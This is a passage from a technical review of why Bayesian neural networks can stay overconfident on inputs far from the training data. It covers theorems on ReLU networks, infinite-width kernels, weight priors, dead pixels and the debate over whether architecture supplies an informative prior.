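where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). This is a formula for the moderation that MacKay described. It shrinks the logit towards zero but never changes its sign, so the classifier's decisions and accuracy stay the same.

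In the last region on a line, m grows in proportion to α. The slope of the logit depends on the weights, so g also grows in proportion to α, and v grows as α². Both the top and the bottom of the fraction are then proportional to α, and the fraction tends to a finite limit. Kristiadi and colleagues bound the confidence in that limit by

sigmoid(‖u‖ / (s_min(J) √(π λ_min(Σ)/8)))

Here u is the slope of the mean logit in the last region, and J holds the derivatives of u with respect to the weights. The smallest singular value of J is s_min(J), and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is λ_min(Σ), the variance of the most tightly constrained combination of weights. The theorem requires at least as many weights as input dimensions.

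A distribution over the last layer alone is enough for a similar result. If the earlier layers are fixed and the last layer's weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the bound is

sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(π λ_min(Σ)/8))

The "just a bit" in the title of "Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks" refers to a Bayesian treatment of only the last layer. The result helped to justify the last-layer Laplace approximation, a popular method that takes little compute and needs no retraining.

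The bound can still permit near-certain predictions. If ‖μ‖ = 5 and λ_min(Σ) = 0.01, it allows a confidence within about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ of 1. Kristiadi and colleagues also point out that the Gaussian doesn't have to be a posterior. Any Gaussian with a positive variance in every direction satisfies the theorem, including one that a modeller picks without looking at any data. The guarantee therefore comes from spreading out the weights of a ReLU network, and Bayes' rule affects it only by setting the width of the spread.

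### Why growing variance can leave confidence high

Suppose the logit has mean 2α and variance s²α² at the scaled input αx. The probit approximation gives a confidence of

sigmoid(2α / √(1 + πs²α²/8))

which tends to sigmoid(2 / (s√(π/8))) as α grows. The limit is 0.96 for s = 1 and 0.69 for s = 4.

| Scaling factor α | Confidence at the mean weights | Function variance, s = 1 | Confidence, s = 1 | Function variance, s = 4 | Confidence, s = 4 |
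|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.845 | 16 | 0.677 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.959 | 1,600 | 0.689 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 0.961 | 160,000 | 0.690 |

The function variance grows without limit in both cases, but the confidence still rises as the input moves away from the data, up to a ceiling set by averaging over the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues prove this in general for networks without constant (bias) terms, where the averaged confidence approaches its limit from below.

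Variance doesn't reduce confidence here because scaling up the input makes every logit larger in magnitude but changes none of their signs. The logit can be treated as α times a random slope with mean 2 and standard deviation s. For s = 1, 97.7% of the slopes are positive. At a very large α, 97.7% of the plausible models therefore assign class 1 a probability near 1, and the other 2.3% assign class 2 a probability near 1. The exact average probability of class 1 is then 0.977, compared with 0.961 under the probit approximation. The logits vary enormously, but a logit of 1,000 and a logit of 3,000 produce practically the same prediction.

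The same reasoning applies to an exact posterior, without linearisation or the probit approximation. Each setting of the weights gives a ReLU network that is affine far along the line, so its predicted probability of class 1 goes to 1 if the slope is positive and to 0 if it is negative. Setting aside networks with a slope of exactly zero, which keep an intermediate prediction like the left side of the two-unit example, the posterior predictive probability of class 1 therefore tends to the posterior probability that the slope is positive. With a Gaussian prior on all the weights, this limit is always below 1, because reversing the signs of the last layer's weights reverses the slope and every setting of the weights has positive posterior density, but the posterior probability of the opposite slope can be tiny.

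So confidence far from the data depends on how strongly the training labels determine which class is more likely in that direction. If 100 times as much data cut s from 4 to 0.4, the limiting confidence would rise from 0.69 to 0.9997 under the probit approximation. If the labels leave the slope undetermined, as in the earlier example of the line with a bend, more data doesn't change the limiting confidence.

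Mutual information behaves better than confidence in this example. For s = 1, its exact value rises with distance, as people expect, from 0.08 bits at α = 1 to 0.14 bits at α = 10, but it levels off at 0.16 bits, well below the maximum of 1 bit. For s = 4, the limit is 0.89 bits.

### What the prior variance does

The spread of the weights depends partly on the prior. In a Laplace approximation, the covariance is

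Σ = (I/σ₀² + H)⁻¹

where σ₀² is the prior variance of each weight and H is the curvature of the training loss without the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a larger σ₀² never raises the confidence at any input. As σ₀² goes to zero, the averaged prediction returns to that of the trained network. As σ₀² grows, the confidence falls towards a limit that depends on the curvature. A combination of weights with zero curvature keeps its full prior variance, so an input whose logit depends on that combination can be driven all the way to a confidence of one half.

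A very large prior variance does not solve the problem, because it also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. If σ₀² is chosen by how well the model predicts held-out data, only inputs near the training data affect the choice. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose σ₀² to balance high likelihood for held-out images with high predictive entropy on images of uniform noise. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but it means the modeller supplied examples of out-of-distribution inputs and adjusted the prior until the model was uncertain about them.

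They then tested detection on ordinary unfamiliar datasets and on uniform noise images multiplied by 100 for two-class problems or 2,000 for problems with more classes. In the two-class CIFAR-10 test, the last-layer Laplace approximation cut average confidence from 98.9% to 50.6% on scaled noise and from 96.3% to 76.4% on ordinary test images.

The theorems don't cover more than two classes, but the experiments do. The table gives AUROCs based on the maximum softmax probability.

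| Trained on | Novel inputs | Trained weights | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 2,000 | 0.109 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise × 2,000 | 0.028 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.788 | 0.804 |
| MNIST | Noise × 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 0.892 | 0.920 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, detection of distant noise improved from far below chance to almost perfect, while detection of house numbers hardly changed. If better detection of distant inputs carried over to ordinary novel images, the second and fourth rows should have improved much more.

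On MNIST, the last-layer method failed even far from the data. Its average confidence on the scaled noise was 99.9%, which is consistent with a limit just below 1. A Laplace approximation over all the layers that kept some of the correlations between weights did much better, with an average confidence of 55.6% and an AUROC of 0.973. On CIFAR-10 noise, however, the same all-layer approximation did worse than the last-layer one, with an AUROC of 0.876. The best approximation far from the data therefore depends on the network and dataset, and the theorems don't predict which it will be.

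### Variance that grows with the cube of distance

In the probit formula, the mean logit and its standard deviation both grow as α. Confidence would fall to one half if the variance grew faster than α². *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) obtains that growth from an infinite number of ReLU units.

Start with a single input x and place ReLU units at regular intervals to the right of zero. The unit at position c outputs max(0, x − c) and has an independent random weight with mean zero. Once x has passed c, the unit adds (x − c)² times its weight variance to the variance of the output. If the spacing shrinks to zero and the weight variances shrink in proportion, the sum becomes an integral:

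∫₀ˣ τ²(x − c)² dc = τ²x³/3

where τ² sets the overall scale. With finitely many units, x eventually passes the last one. All of them are then on, and the variance grows only as x². The cubic growth comes from new units switching on however far x goes. An infinite number of units isn't enough by itself, since the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU layer under the usual weight prior still has quadratic variance.

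Kristiadi and colleagues build a Gaussian process from units facing in both directions, average it over the input's coordinates, and add it to a trained Bayesian network. The process has mean zero, so it doesn't change the mean logits. Its variance is close to zero near the origin, where the modeller is supposed to place the training data by centring and scaling them. The training labels therefore carry almost no information about the added process, so its posterior is nearly the same as its prior. They prove that, under linearisation and a multiclass probit approximation, the probability of each of the C classes tends to 1/C as the input moves away from the origin along any line.

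Adding a cubic term of 0.01α³ to the earlier variance for s = 1 gives the following confidences.

| Scaling factor α | Variance α² | Variance α² + 0.01α³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| 10 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| 100 | 0.961 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 0.961 | 0.724 |
| 10,000 | 0.961 | 0.579 |

The confidence approaches one half slowly, because the argument of the sigmoid falls only as 1/√α. At α = 10 the extra term has almost no effect, and confidence is still higher than at α = 1. A larger cubic term would take effect at smaller α, but might reduce confidence on familiar inputs.

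The theorem establishes the behaviour at infinity, but Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that the added process has little effect near the data. To improve detection there, they also placed infinite sets of ReLU units on the network's hidden features, since an image close to the training data in pixels may have unusual features. They tested this version on five unfamiliar datasets for each training set. Adding the process, tuned on held-out data, reduced the average FPR@95 of a last-layer Laplace approximation from 24.8% to 3.9% for MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure fell to 24.2% only when they also tuned the process on synthetic noise images. The version with the guaranteed limit was therefore not reliably better at detecting ordinary novel images.

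As with the RBF kernel, the uncertainty at a distance comes from the modeller's prior.

### Scores that stop changing

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion about ReLU classifiers. They scale one input coordinate and leave the others fixed, which suits tables of measurements better than images. For example, if someone enters a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms, that input grows by a factor of 1,000 and nothing else changes.

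By the same argument about convex regions, the scaled input eventually stays in a single region for each network. The theorem assumes that the matrix of slopes in that region has no zero entries, so every logit keeps changing as the coordinate grows. If this assumption holds for every network in a finite set, the uncertainty scores converge to fixed values. The result covers maximum softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities, predictive entropy and mutual information. The networks can be members of an ensemble, dropout samples, or samples from an approximate posterior.

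Ulmer and Cinà prove that uncertainty scores converge to a fixed value as an input moves away from the training data, but this is too weak to support their conclusion that these methods can't detect OOD inputs reliably. They expected a reliable detector to become ever more uncertain as the input moves away. However, every score their theorem covers has a maximum, so even an ideal detector whose uncertainty rose steadily towards that maximum would converge to a fixed value. The theorem doesn't establish whether that value is high or low.

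The mutual information depends on how the networks divide between classes. If no two classes have the same slope in the scaled coordinate, each network becomes completely certain of one class. The averaged prediction then gives each class the share of networks that chose it, and the mutual information is the entropy of those shares. If seven of ten networks choose one class and three choose another, the mutual information tends to 0.88 bits, which would probably stand out against the values for familiar inputs. If all ten choose the same class, it tends to zero. The theorem gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

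In Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on two interlocking half-moons of points, single networks and ordinary ensembles produced large open areas of unchanging certainty. An ensemble trained with a method designed to keep its members diverse had fewer of these areas. In the plots of mutual information, however, uncertainty was lowest around the training data, as is usually expected. The assumption about zero entries failed at about 6.3% of the plotted points. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the result extends to GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU that many newer networks use.

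### An extra class that wins at a distance

The far-away problem can also be fixed without a posterior. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add one class to an ordinary network to represent inputs that belong to none of the others. If G(x) is the vector of features in front of the last layer, the ordinary classes have logits

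wₖ·G(x) + bₖ

and the extra class has the logit

w·G(x)² + b

where the square applies to each feature separately and every entry of w is positive. When the features grow, the squared term eventually overtakes any linear one. Rashid and colleagues prove that no ordinary class can approach a probability of 1 at a distance, whatever network produces the features. For ReLU networks, under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, they prove that the extra class wins for almost every direction.

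The extra class may overtake the ordinary classes only very far from the data. For example, if a single feature equals α, an ordinary class has the logit 2α, and the extra class has the logit 0.01α² − 5, then the extra class has the larger logit only when α exceeds about 202. At α = 100 the logits are 200 and 95, so the network is still practically certain of the ordinary class. To make the extra class useful closer to the data, Rashid and colleagues train it on 300,000 unrelated images.

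The paper compared several methods on images of uniform noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six ordinary tests, four with other image datasets and two with unscaled noise. The table gives the FPR@95 for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Distant noise | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100.0% | 51.1% |
| Mixture of normal distributions fitted to the features | 0.0% | 38.0% |
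| Training for uniform predictions on unrelated images | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| Extra class with a linear logit | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Extra class with a squared logit | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The second and third rows show most clearly that a method can do well on distant noise and poorly on ordinary novel images, or the reverse. The mixture model caught all the distant noise but accepted 38% of the ordinary novel images. Training on unrelated images cut that figure to 11.7%, but the network then accepted every distant noise image as familiar. On MNIST, the mixture model did worse than the standard network on the ordinary tests, at 47.7% against 10.9%. The two extra-class methods did about equally well there, so the squared logit helped only on distant inputs. Both methods train on unrelated images, which probably explains their success on ordinary tests.

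Rashid and colleagues also remark that layer normalisation prevents arbitrarily high confidence. It rescales the values inside a network to a standard size for each input, so the logits that follow it stay within fixed bounds. Those bounds can be loose, however. In a two-class problem, a logit limited to 10 still allows a confidence of 0.99995.

### Distant inputs and ordinary novel ones

Pixel values have a fixed range, so nobody can scale an image indefinitely. A photograph with a brightest pixel of 0.8 can grow by a factor of 1.25 before it leaves the range, while the median noise image for CIFAR-10 had to grow by a factor of 8.1 before the network reached 99.9% confidence. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. Their experiments with clipped and modified noise images show that a network can also be confidently wrong within the range, but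 this doesn't follow from the theorem.

The theorems matter more for inputs without natural bounds, such as financial amounts or sensor readings, where a fault or a wrong unit can produce a value thousands of times too large. A simple range check on each input would also catch many of these cases.

The limits are taken by scaling an input, which moves it away from the origin. This moves it away from the data only if the data lie near the origin or the scaling factor is large enough. In the earlier regression through the origin, with training inputs centred on 10, scaling an input from 1 to 10 moved it into the middle of the data, but its function variance still rose by a factor of 100.

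Even for inputs in a suitable position, a limit at infinity doesn't constrain predictions at moderate distances. Suppose the training inputs and the novel inputs of interest all lie within a distance R of the origin. A modeller can add a random function that is zero within R and has rapidly growing variance beyond it. Predictions then approach uniform at infinity, but those within R don't change. The modeller could also change the functions within R without affecting the limit. A chest X-ray and a photograph of a cat have pixel values in the same range, so a guarantee about infinity doesn't ensure that a cat-and-dog classifier will be uncertain about the X-ray.

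Gaps between clusters of data are a clear case. Let half the training inputs be at −5 and half at 5, and fit a straight line with an intercept, using a weak prior. With N labels and noise variance σ², the earlier formula for linear regression gives a function variance of approximately

(σ²/N) × (1 + x²/25)

| Input | Function variance, in units of σ²/N |
|---|---|
| 0, in the middle of the gap | 1 |
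| 5, at a training cluster | 2 |
| 50, far outside | 101 |

The variance grows without limit outside the range of the data, as it does for the Gaussian-weight networks above. In the middle of the gap, it is half its value at the training inputs, although no training input lies within a distance of 5. It is low there because the data determine the line well at both ends of the gap, and this determines its middle. Approximate inference can also produce false certainty between clusters, but it is not the cause here because inference is exact. A model that allowed the function to bend between the clusters would have higher variance there. Whether a model allows this depends on its architecture and the prior on its weights.

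## How architecture and weight prior decide a network's uncertainty away from the data

The choice of architecture and weight prior determines the function-space prior, and therefore how much a network's functions can bend between clusters of data. Modellers rarely set this directly. A function is sampled from the function-space prior by drawing a set of weights from the weight prior and computing the network's output at every input.

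At an input x away from the data, the posterior uncertainty about the network's output f(x) depends on how the prior relates f(x) to the outputs at the training inputs. If the prior makes them independent, the labels carry no information about f(x), so its posterior is the same as its prior. If those outputs determine f(x) completely, as two points determine a line, enough labels remove all the uncertainty. Most networks are between these extremes, and for very wide networks the relationship has an exact formula.

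### Networks of infinite width

Take a network with one input and H hidden units:

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ h(uⱼx + cⱼ)

Here h is the activation function, such as ReLU. All the weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero, and each output weight vⱼ has variance σ_w²/H. The output is then a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as H grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs. An infinitely wide network is therefore a Gaussian process with the kernel

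k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(ux + c) h(ux′ + c)]

where σ_b² is the prior variance of the output bias b, and E averages over the prior on u and c.

Neal showed in 1996 that the prior over functions of a Bayesian network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as the layer widens, and two groups extended this result to deeper networks in 2018. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the exact posterior also converges. With Gaussian label noise, the Gaussian process formula therefore gives the posterior variance of an infinitely wide Bayesian network's function without approximate inference.

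A wide network's activation function determines whether the network shares the RBF kernel's constant prior variance and its covariance that fades with distance. We set σ_w² and the prior variances of u, c and b to 1.

For ReLU units, the prior variance is 1.5 + 0.5x², so it grows as x moves away from 0. The covariance also does not necessarily shrink as inputs get farther apart. The covariance of f(5) with f(0) is 2.1, and with f(20) it is 51.5, although 20 is three times as far from 5 as 0 is.

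The error function is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. A network that uses it has a prior variance between 1.46 and 2. The covariance of f(5) with f(x) falls only from 1.88 at x = 5 to 1.85 in the limit of large x, because most units have levelled off by x = 5 and their outputs barely change after that.

Cosine units come much closer to the RBF kernel:

k(x, x′) = 1 + ½ exp(−(x − x′)²/2) + ½ exp(−(x + x′)²/2 − 2)

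The first term comes from the output bias, which shifts the function equally everywhere. The second is half an RBF kernel. The third is small and matters only when x′ is near −x.

In an RBF network, the hidden units are bumps whose centres have a Gaussian prior. The covariance the bumps contribute fades with the distance between inputs, but their prior variance also fades with distance from the origin, because the prior places few centres far out. The relevance vector machine had the same weakness. As the prior on the centres widens, the kernel approaches an ordinary RBF kernel.

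The next table shows the effect on the posterior in the earlier gap between clusters at −5 and 5, with one label at each of those inputs and a noise variance of 0.02. The RBF network's bumps have width 1, and their centres have a prior standard deviation of 5. Its output weights are scaled to give the bumps a prior variance of 1 at zero.

| Hidden units | Prior variance at 0 | Prior variance at 20 | Posterior variance at 5 | Posterior variance at 0 | Posterior variance at 20 |
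|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.50 | 201.5 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 11.6 |
| Error function | 1.46 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Cosine | 1.57 | 1.50 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| RBF | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.24 |

The posterior variance at the training input 5 is the same in every row, but the networks differ in which untrained region is more uncertain. The ReLU network is far more uncertain at 20 than in the gap. The error-function network is more uncertain in the gap, although 20 is three times as far from the nearest label, because the label at 5 almost determines its output at 20. The cosine network has similar variance in both places. The RBF network has almost no bumps near 20, so nearly all its remaining uncertainty there is about the output bias, which further labels anywhere would reduce.

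### Exact inference and HMC in two dimensions

D'Angelo and Henning compared these kinds of network on two-dimensional data, where uncertainty is easy to plot. For the first comparison, they drew 20 training inputs from two round clusters centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2). As in their MNIST tests, they used regression, which keeps inference exact for the infinite networks, and measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the function.

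All the architectures D'Angelo and Henning tried fitted the task well, but their uncertainty away from the clusters varied greatly. The cosine network's uncertainty looked like the RBF kernel's, low around the clusters and high elsewhere. The RBF network's uncertainty also followed the clusters, but it faded towards the edges of the plot, as it does at 20 in the table. The uncertainty of a ReLU network with two hidden layers did not follow the clusters. D'Angelo and Henning also plotted covariance against distance for pairs of training inputs and found no consistent relationship for the common architectures.

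They then ran HMC on finite versions of the ReLU, cosine and RBF networks. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding infinite network. Poor inference is therefore unlikely to have caused the ReLU network's behaviour, since the same pattern appeared under exact inference in the infinite network and under HMC, a careful sampling method, in the finite one. However, the comparison rests on plots, with no numerical measure of agreement.

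The second dataset was the pair of concentric rings on which the RBF kernel had done well. The RBF network also gave high uncertainty in the two empty regions, at the centre and between the rings, but ReLU networks did not. The RBF network's uncertainty fell again far from the origin, which a wider prior on the centres of the bumps counteracts.

A calculation for an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer helps explain the failure at the centre. Suppose the labels determine the function exactly on a circle of radius 3.5, about where the inner ring lies. By symmetry, only the function's average over the circle is informative about its value at the centre. Knowing that average lowers the variance at the centre from 1.50 to 0.39. Under an RBF kernel with a length scale of 1, the variance there stays at its prior value of 1.00. The ReLU network's prior variance is also lowest at the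 centre. On the outer ring, at radius 8.5, it is about 13 times as high, so the network needs more information from nearby labels there just to reduce the variance to the centre's prior level.

D'Angelo and Henning also tested classification on the two clusters, using HMC on networks with 5 ReLU units, 100 cosine units or 500 RBF units. The pattern was much the same as in regression. The ReLU networks gave similar logits and similar predicted probabilities in some regions without any training data. The spread among the cosine and RBF networks was more useful for flagging out-of-distribution inputs. D'Angelo and Henning caution that their explanation for regression, that the variance resembles a density estimate, does not carry over to classification, where the posterior has no closed form.

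All of these datasets are low-dimensional. Henning and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation in the earlier, shorter paper and attributed it to computational cost. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, so the results do refute the claim that a Bayesian network's exact posterior becomes more uncertain wherever data are absent, but they are much weaker evidence about large image classifiers.

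The two-digit MNIST tasks described earlier provide some evidence in higher dimensions. D'Angelo and Henning plotted the uncertainty of an infinite ReLU network on flat slices through the space of images. The uncertainty was not always lowest at the training images, and the points where it was lowest barely looked like digits. Yet uncertainty computed with the same kernel had detected images of clothing almost perfectly. A posterior can therefore detect one unfamiliar dataset well even though its regions of low uncertainty do not match the training data.

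### Changing only the weight prior

Two networks with the same architecture can also behave differently away from the data if their weights have different priors. The infinite-width argument requires the variance of the output weights to shrink as 1/H. Without this scaling, each new unit adds a fixed amount of variance to the function. For the one-layer ReLU network above, the prior variance at x = 0 becomes 1 + 0.5H instead of 1.5. With 100 units, the variance is 51, so the prior standard deviation rises from 1.2 to 7.1.

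D'Angelo and Henning used HMC to fit the same network to a one-dimensional curve, once with a width-scaled weight prior and once with an unscaled one. The 20 training inputs lay in three short intervals. Both versions fitted the training data well, so there was little reason to prefer either prior on fit alone, but their uncertainty outside the intervals differed greatly.

D'Angelo and Henning accept that many weight priors may generalise well to inputs from the training distribution, but claim that the same priors can produce very different uncertainty outside it. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) concludes from HMC experiments that the details of the weight prior have only a minor effect on performance, while the architecture has a major one. The two findings are compatible because labels constrain the function near the data, which hides much of the difference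 between priors.

Silvestro and Andermann (2020), in *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, tested the effect of the weight prior on real classification tasks. They used small ReLU networks with two hidden layers and one of four weight priors: uniform between −5 and 5, standard normal, Laplace, or a Cauchy distribution cut off at −5 and 5. They left one or more classes out of the training data and sampled the posterior with 100 million steps of a Markov chain. They counted a false positive when the network assigned an input from an unseen class to a known class with a posterior probability above 0.95.

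| False positives on unseen classes | Uniform | Normal | Cauchy | Laplace | Ordinary network with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian wines | 4.2% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 31.3% |
| Influenza subtypes | 1.4% | 4.0% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Synthetic classes | 22.8% | 15.2% | 13.3% | 14.8% | 62.6% |
| MNIST digits | 9.8% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 30.3% |

No prior was best on every dataset. The wine results are too close to separate the priors, since the networks made only two, three or four mistakes on the 48 wines in the unseen class, depending on the prior. On the influenza data, the false-positive rate was at least 40 times higher under the normal prior than under the Laplace prior. Yet under all four priors, the networks classified the known subtypes with 100% accuracy and confidently recognised about 99% or more of those samples. Lower confidence on all inputs therefore cannot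 explain the Laplace prior's lower false-positive rate.

The MNIST results are consistent with that explanation. The uniform prior had the most false positives, but it also had the largest share of familiar digits confidently recognised, 53.5% against 49.0% for the normal prior. A different threshold might have narrowed the gap between the two priors.

The four priors differ in scale as well as shape, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either. The uniform prior has a variance of 8.3, compared with 1 for the normal and 2 for the Laplace. The score also includes aleatoric uncertainty. Still, only the weight prior changed in each of these tests, while the network and data stayed the same.

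All four Bayesian networks had far fewer false positives than the dropout network on every dataset. This supports the usual expectation, at least for small networks and withheld classes. But Silvestro and Andermann point out that a different configuration might have improved the ordinary network's results.

### Pixels that are always zero

In some cases, the posterior over a weight is exactly its prior. This can happen to a first-layer weight attached to a pixel near the corner of an MNIST image, because those pixels are black in every training digit. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, 2021) used these "dead pixels" to explain why accurate Bayesian inference can make a network less accurate on altered images.

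Suppose pixel i is zero in every training image. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A unit in the first layer multiplies pixel i by a weight wᵢ. The product is zero for every training image, whatever the value of wᵢ.
2. The likelihood therefore does not depend on wᵢ.
3. If the prior makes wᵢ independent of the other weights, the posterior for wᵢ is the same as its prior, however many labels there are.
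4. If pixel i has a brightness of c in a test image, each network sampled from the posterior adds a random amount, cwᵢ, to the input of that unit.

Ordinary training avoids this problem if it penalises large weights. It then seeks the single most probable setting of the weights, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Since wᵢ has no effect on the fit, a prior centred on zero makes its MAP value zero, so the pixel doesn't affect the network's output.

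The random amounts can be large. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior variance of 1/100 for each weight on MNIST. If 100 dead pixels turn on with brightness 1, their combined contribution to a unit's input has a variance of 100 × 1/100 = 1, whereas in the MAP network they contribute nothing.

Dead pixels are one case of a more general mechanism. If two pixels are equal in every training image, the labels can constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues prove that first-layer weights keep their prior distribution along any direction in input space in which the training data never vary, provided the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance. A convolutional network applies the same weights to small patches all over an image, so the relevant directions are those in which the patches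 never vary.

They checked the prediction by sampling weights with HMC. Along directions in which MNIST images barely vary, the sampled weights followed their prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise to test images along the 50 directions of least variation hurt the Bayesian network's performance but not the MAP network's. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both similarly.

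The next table gives the accuracy of their fully connected network on MNIST digits. The middle column is for a variational approximation to the posterior that uses an independent Gaussian for each weight.

| Test digits | MAP | Variational | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |

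The three networks perform almost equally well on unaltered digits, but HMC does much worse than the others on noisy digits and digits with changed brightness. With a larger network, HMC beats the MAP solution by more than five percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but reaches only 44% accuracy on heavily pixelated ones, compared with 69% for MAP.

When an input moves in a direction the training data never explored, the posterior for the weights involved matches the prior, so the sampled networks can disagree. This is the strongest reason so far to expect a Bayesian network to flag unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov and colleagues also prove that when a dead pixel is bright enough, the class a sampled network predicts no longer depends on the rest of the image, assuming a bound on the other weights and a clear margin between the top class and the rest. If the sampled networks' predictions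 are spread over many classes, mutual information will be high, but the trained later layers may lead most of the networks to predict the same class.

The mechanism responds to changes in the input whether or not they matter for the label. As with the infrared cat, disagreement about a noisy 7 helps to flag the image as unusual but is harmful when the aim is to read it. The mechanism also misses some novel images. A handwritten letter drawn only with pixels that the digits also use turns on no dead pixels. If it also lies within the other directions in which the digits vary, the mechanism adds no disagreement.

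The experiments measured accuracy, likelihood and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy), so they give only indirect evidence about detecting out-of-distribution inputs. On altered CIFAR-10 images, a small Bayesian network had better likelihood and calibration than the MAP solution on average, despite lower accuracy on many types of alteration. This is consistent with the Bayesian network being less confident when it was wrong. But at the highest intensity of pixelation and of one type of noise, it did worse than MAP on both likelihood and calibration.

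The loss of accuracy comes from combining random weights with a nonlinear network. In a model that is linear in its weights, random contributions with mean zero cancel in the average prediction, so it equals the MAP prediction. They still increase the variance, which can therefore flag a new input without making the prediction worse. In a nonlinear network, the random contributions can also change the average.

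This mechanism affects the exact posterior but not some popular substitutes for it. A deep ensemble consists of several MAP solutions, all of which set the weights of dead pixels near zero if training penalises large weights. A bright corner therefore has little effect on the members' predictions and does not make them disagree. Izmailov and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why ensembles are robust. When an ensemble does detect an unfamiliar dataset, then, the cause is probably not a return to the prior along unexplored directions.

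Izmailov and colleagues changed the shape of the weight prior, trying Laplace, Student-t and others, but all of them did badly on MNIST with Gaussian noise, changed brightness or added fog. HMC was more accurate on many altered images, especially noisy ones, with a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance along directions in which the training inputs do not vary. But this prior works by shrinking the random weights along those directions, so it should also remove most of the disagreement between sampled networks that a bright corner would have caused.

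### Is the architecture informative enough?

A public dispute that began on Twitter in late 2019 also centred on the importance of the prior. Gelada and Buckman made the critics' case in a blog post, *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*, arguing that a Bayesian network's uncertainty is useful only if its prior favours functions that generalise well, and that nobody had shown this for the usual priors.

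Their argument starts from the fact that a large network can fit almost any labels, including wrong ones. Let D be a correctly labelled training set, and add some wrongly labelled images to it. A network g can fit all of these labels, so it fits D perfectly and still gives wrong answers on the added images. The true function f* also fits D perfectly. The likelihood of D is therefore the same for both, and

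p(g | D) / p(f* | D) = p(g) / p(f*)

If the prior gives g and f* similar probability, so does the posterior, and more training data of the same kind will not change the ratio as long as g fits those data too. Gelada and Buckman call such a prior "generalization-agnostic". They suspect that Gaussian weight priors are nearly agnostic in this sense, because training usually moves the weights only a little from their starting values, whether the labels are right or wrong, and a Gaussian gives nearby weights similar density. They describe this part of the argument as speculation.

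Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, had already replied to the original Twitter criticism, arguing that a vague prior over weights does not imply a vague prior over functions. A convolutional network treats an object similarly wherever it appears in an image, so even random weights produce structured functions. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, develop the point by distinguishing the datasets a model can fit from those it makes probable. They show that a Gaussian process can also fit images with random labels perfectly, yet generalise well when the labels are correct. For Bayesian neural networks, the marginal likelihood is higher for correctly labelled data than for data with noisy labels. A model's ability to fit wrong labels therefore does not show that its prior gives no preference to functions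 that generalise.

The step from individual functions to predictions also has a gap. As with the earlier yes-or-no question, a prediction depends on the total probability of each answer, and those totals can differ even if all settings of the weights have equal prior density. Wilson makes the related argument that settings which generalise well take up far more of the weight space and so dominate the average.

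Wilson and Izmailov have the stronger argument on generalisation, because a network's architecture supplies a good deal of information, unlike the earlier prior that treats every label as a separate coin flip.

Their reply explains why plausible networks agree about a new digit, but not why they would disagree about a shirt, so it does not establish that the same prior gives useful uncertainty on novel inputs. The infinite error-function network is a counterexample to Wilson's claim that epistemic uncertainty should grow as we move away from the data because more functions are consistent with the observations. Its variance was 0.35 in the gap and 0.12 at a point three times as far from the nearest label. Its informative prior makes the function nearly constant at large inputs.

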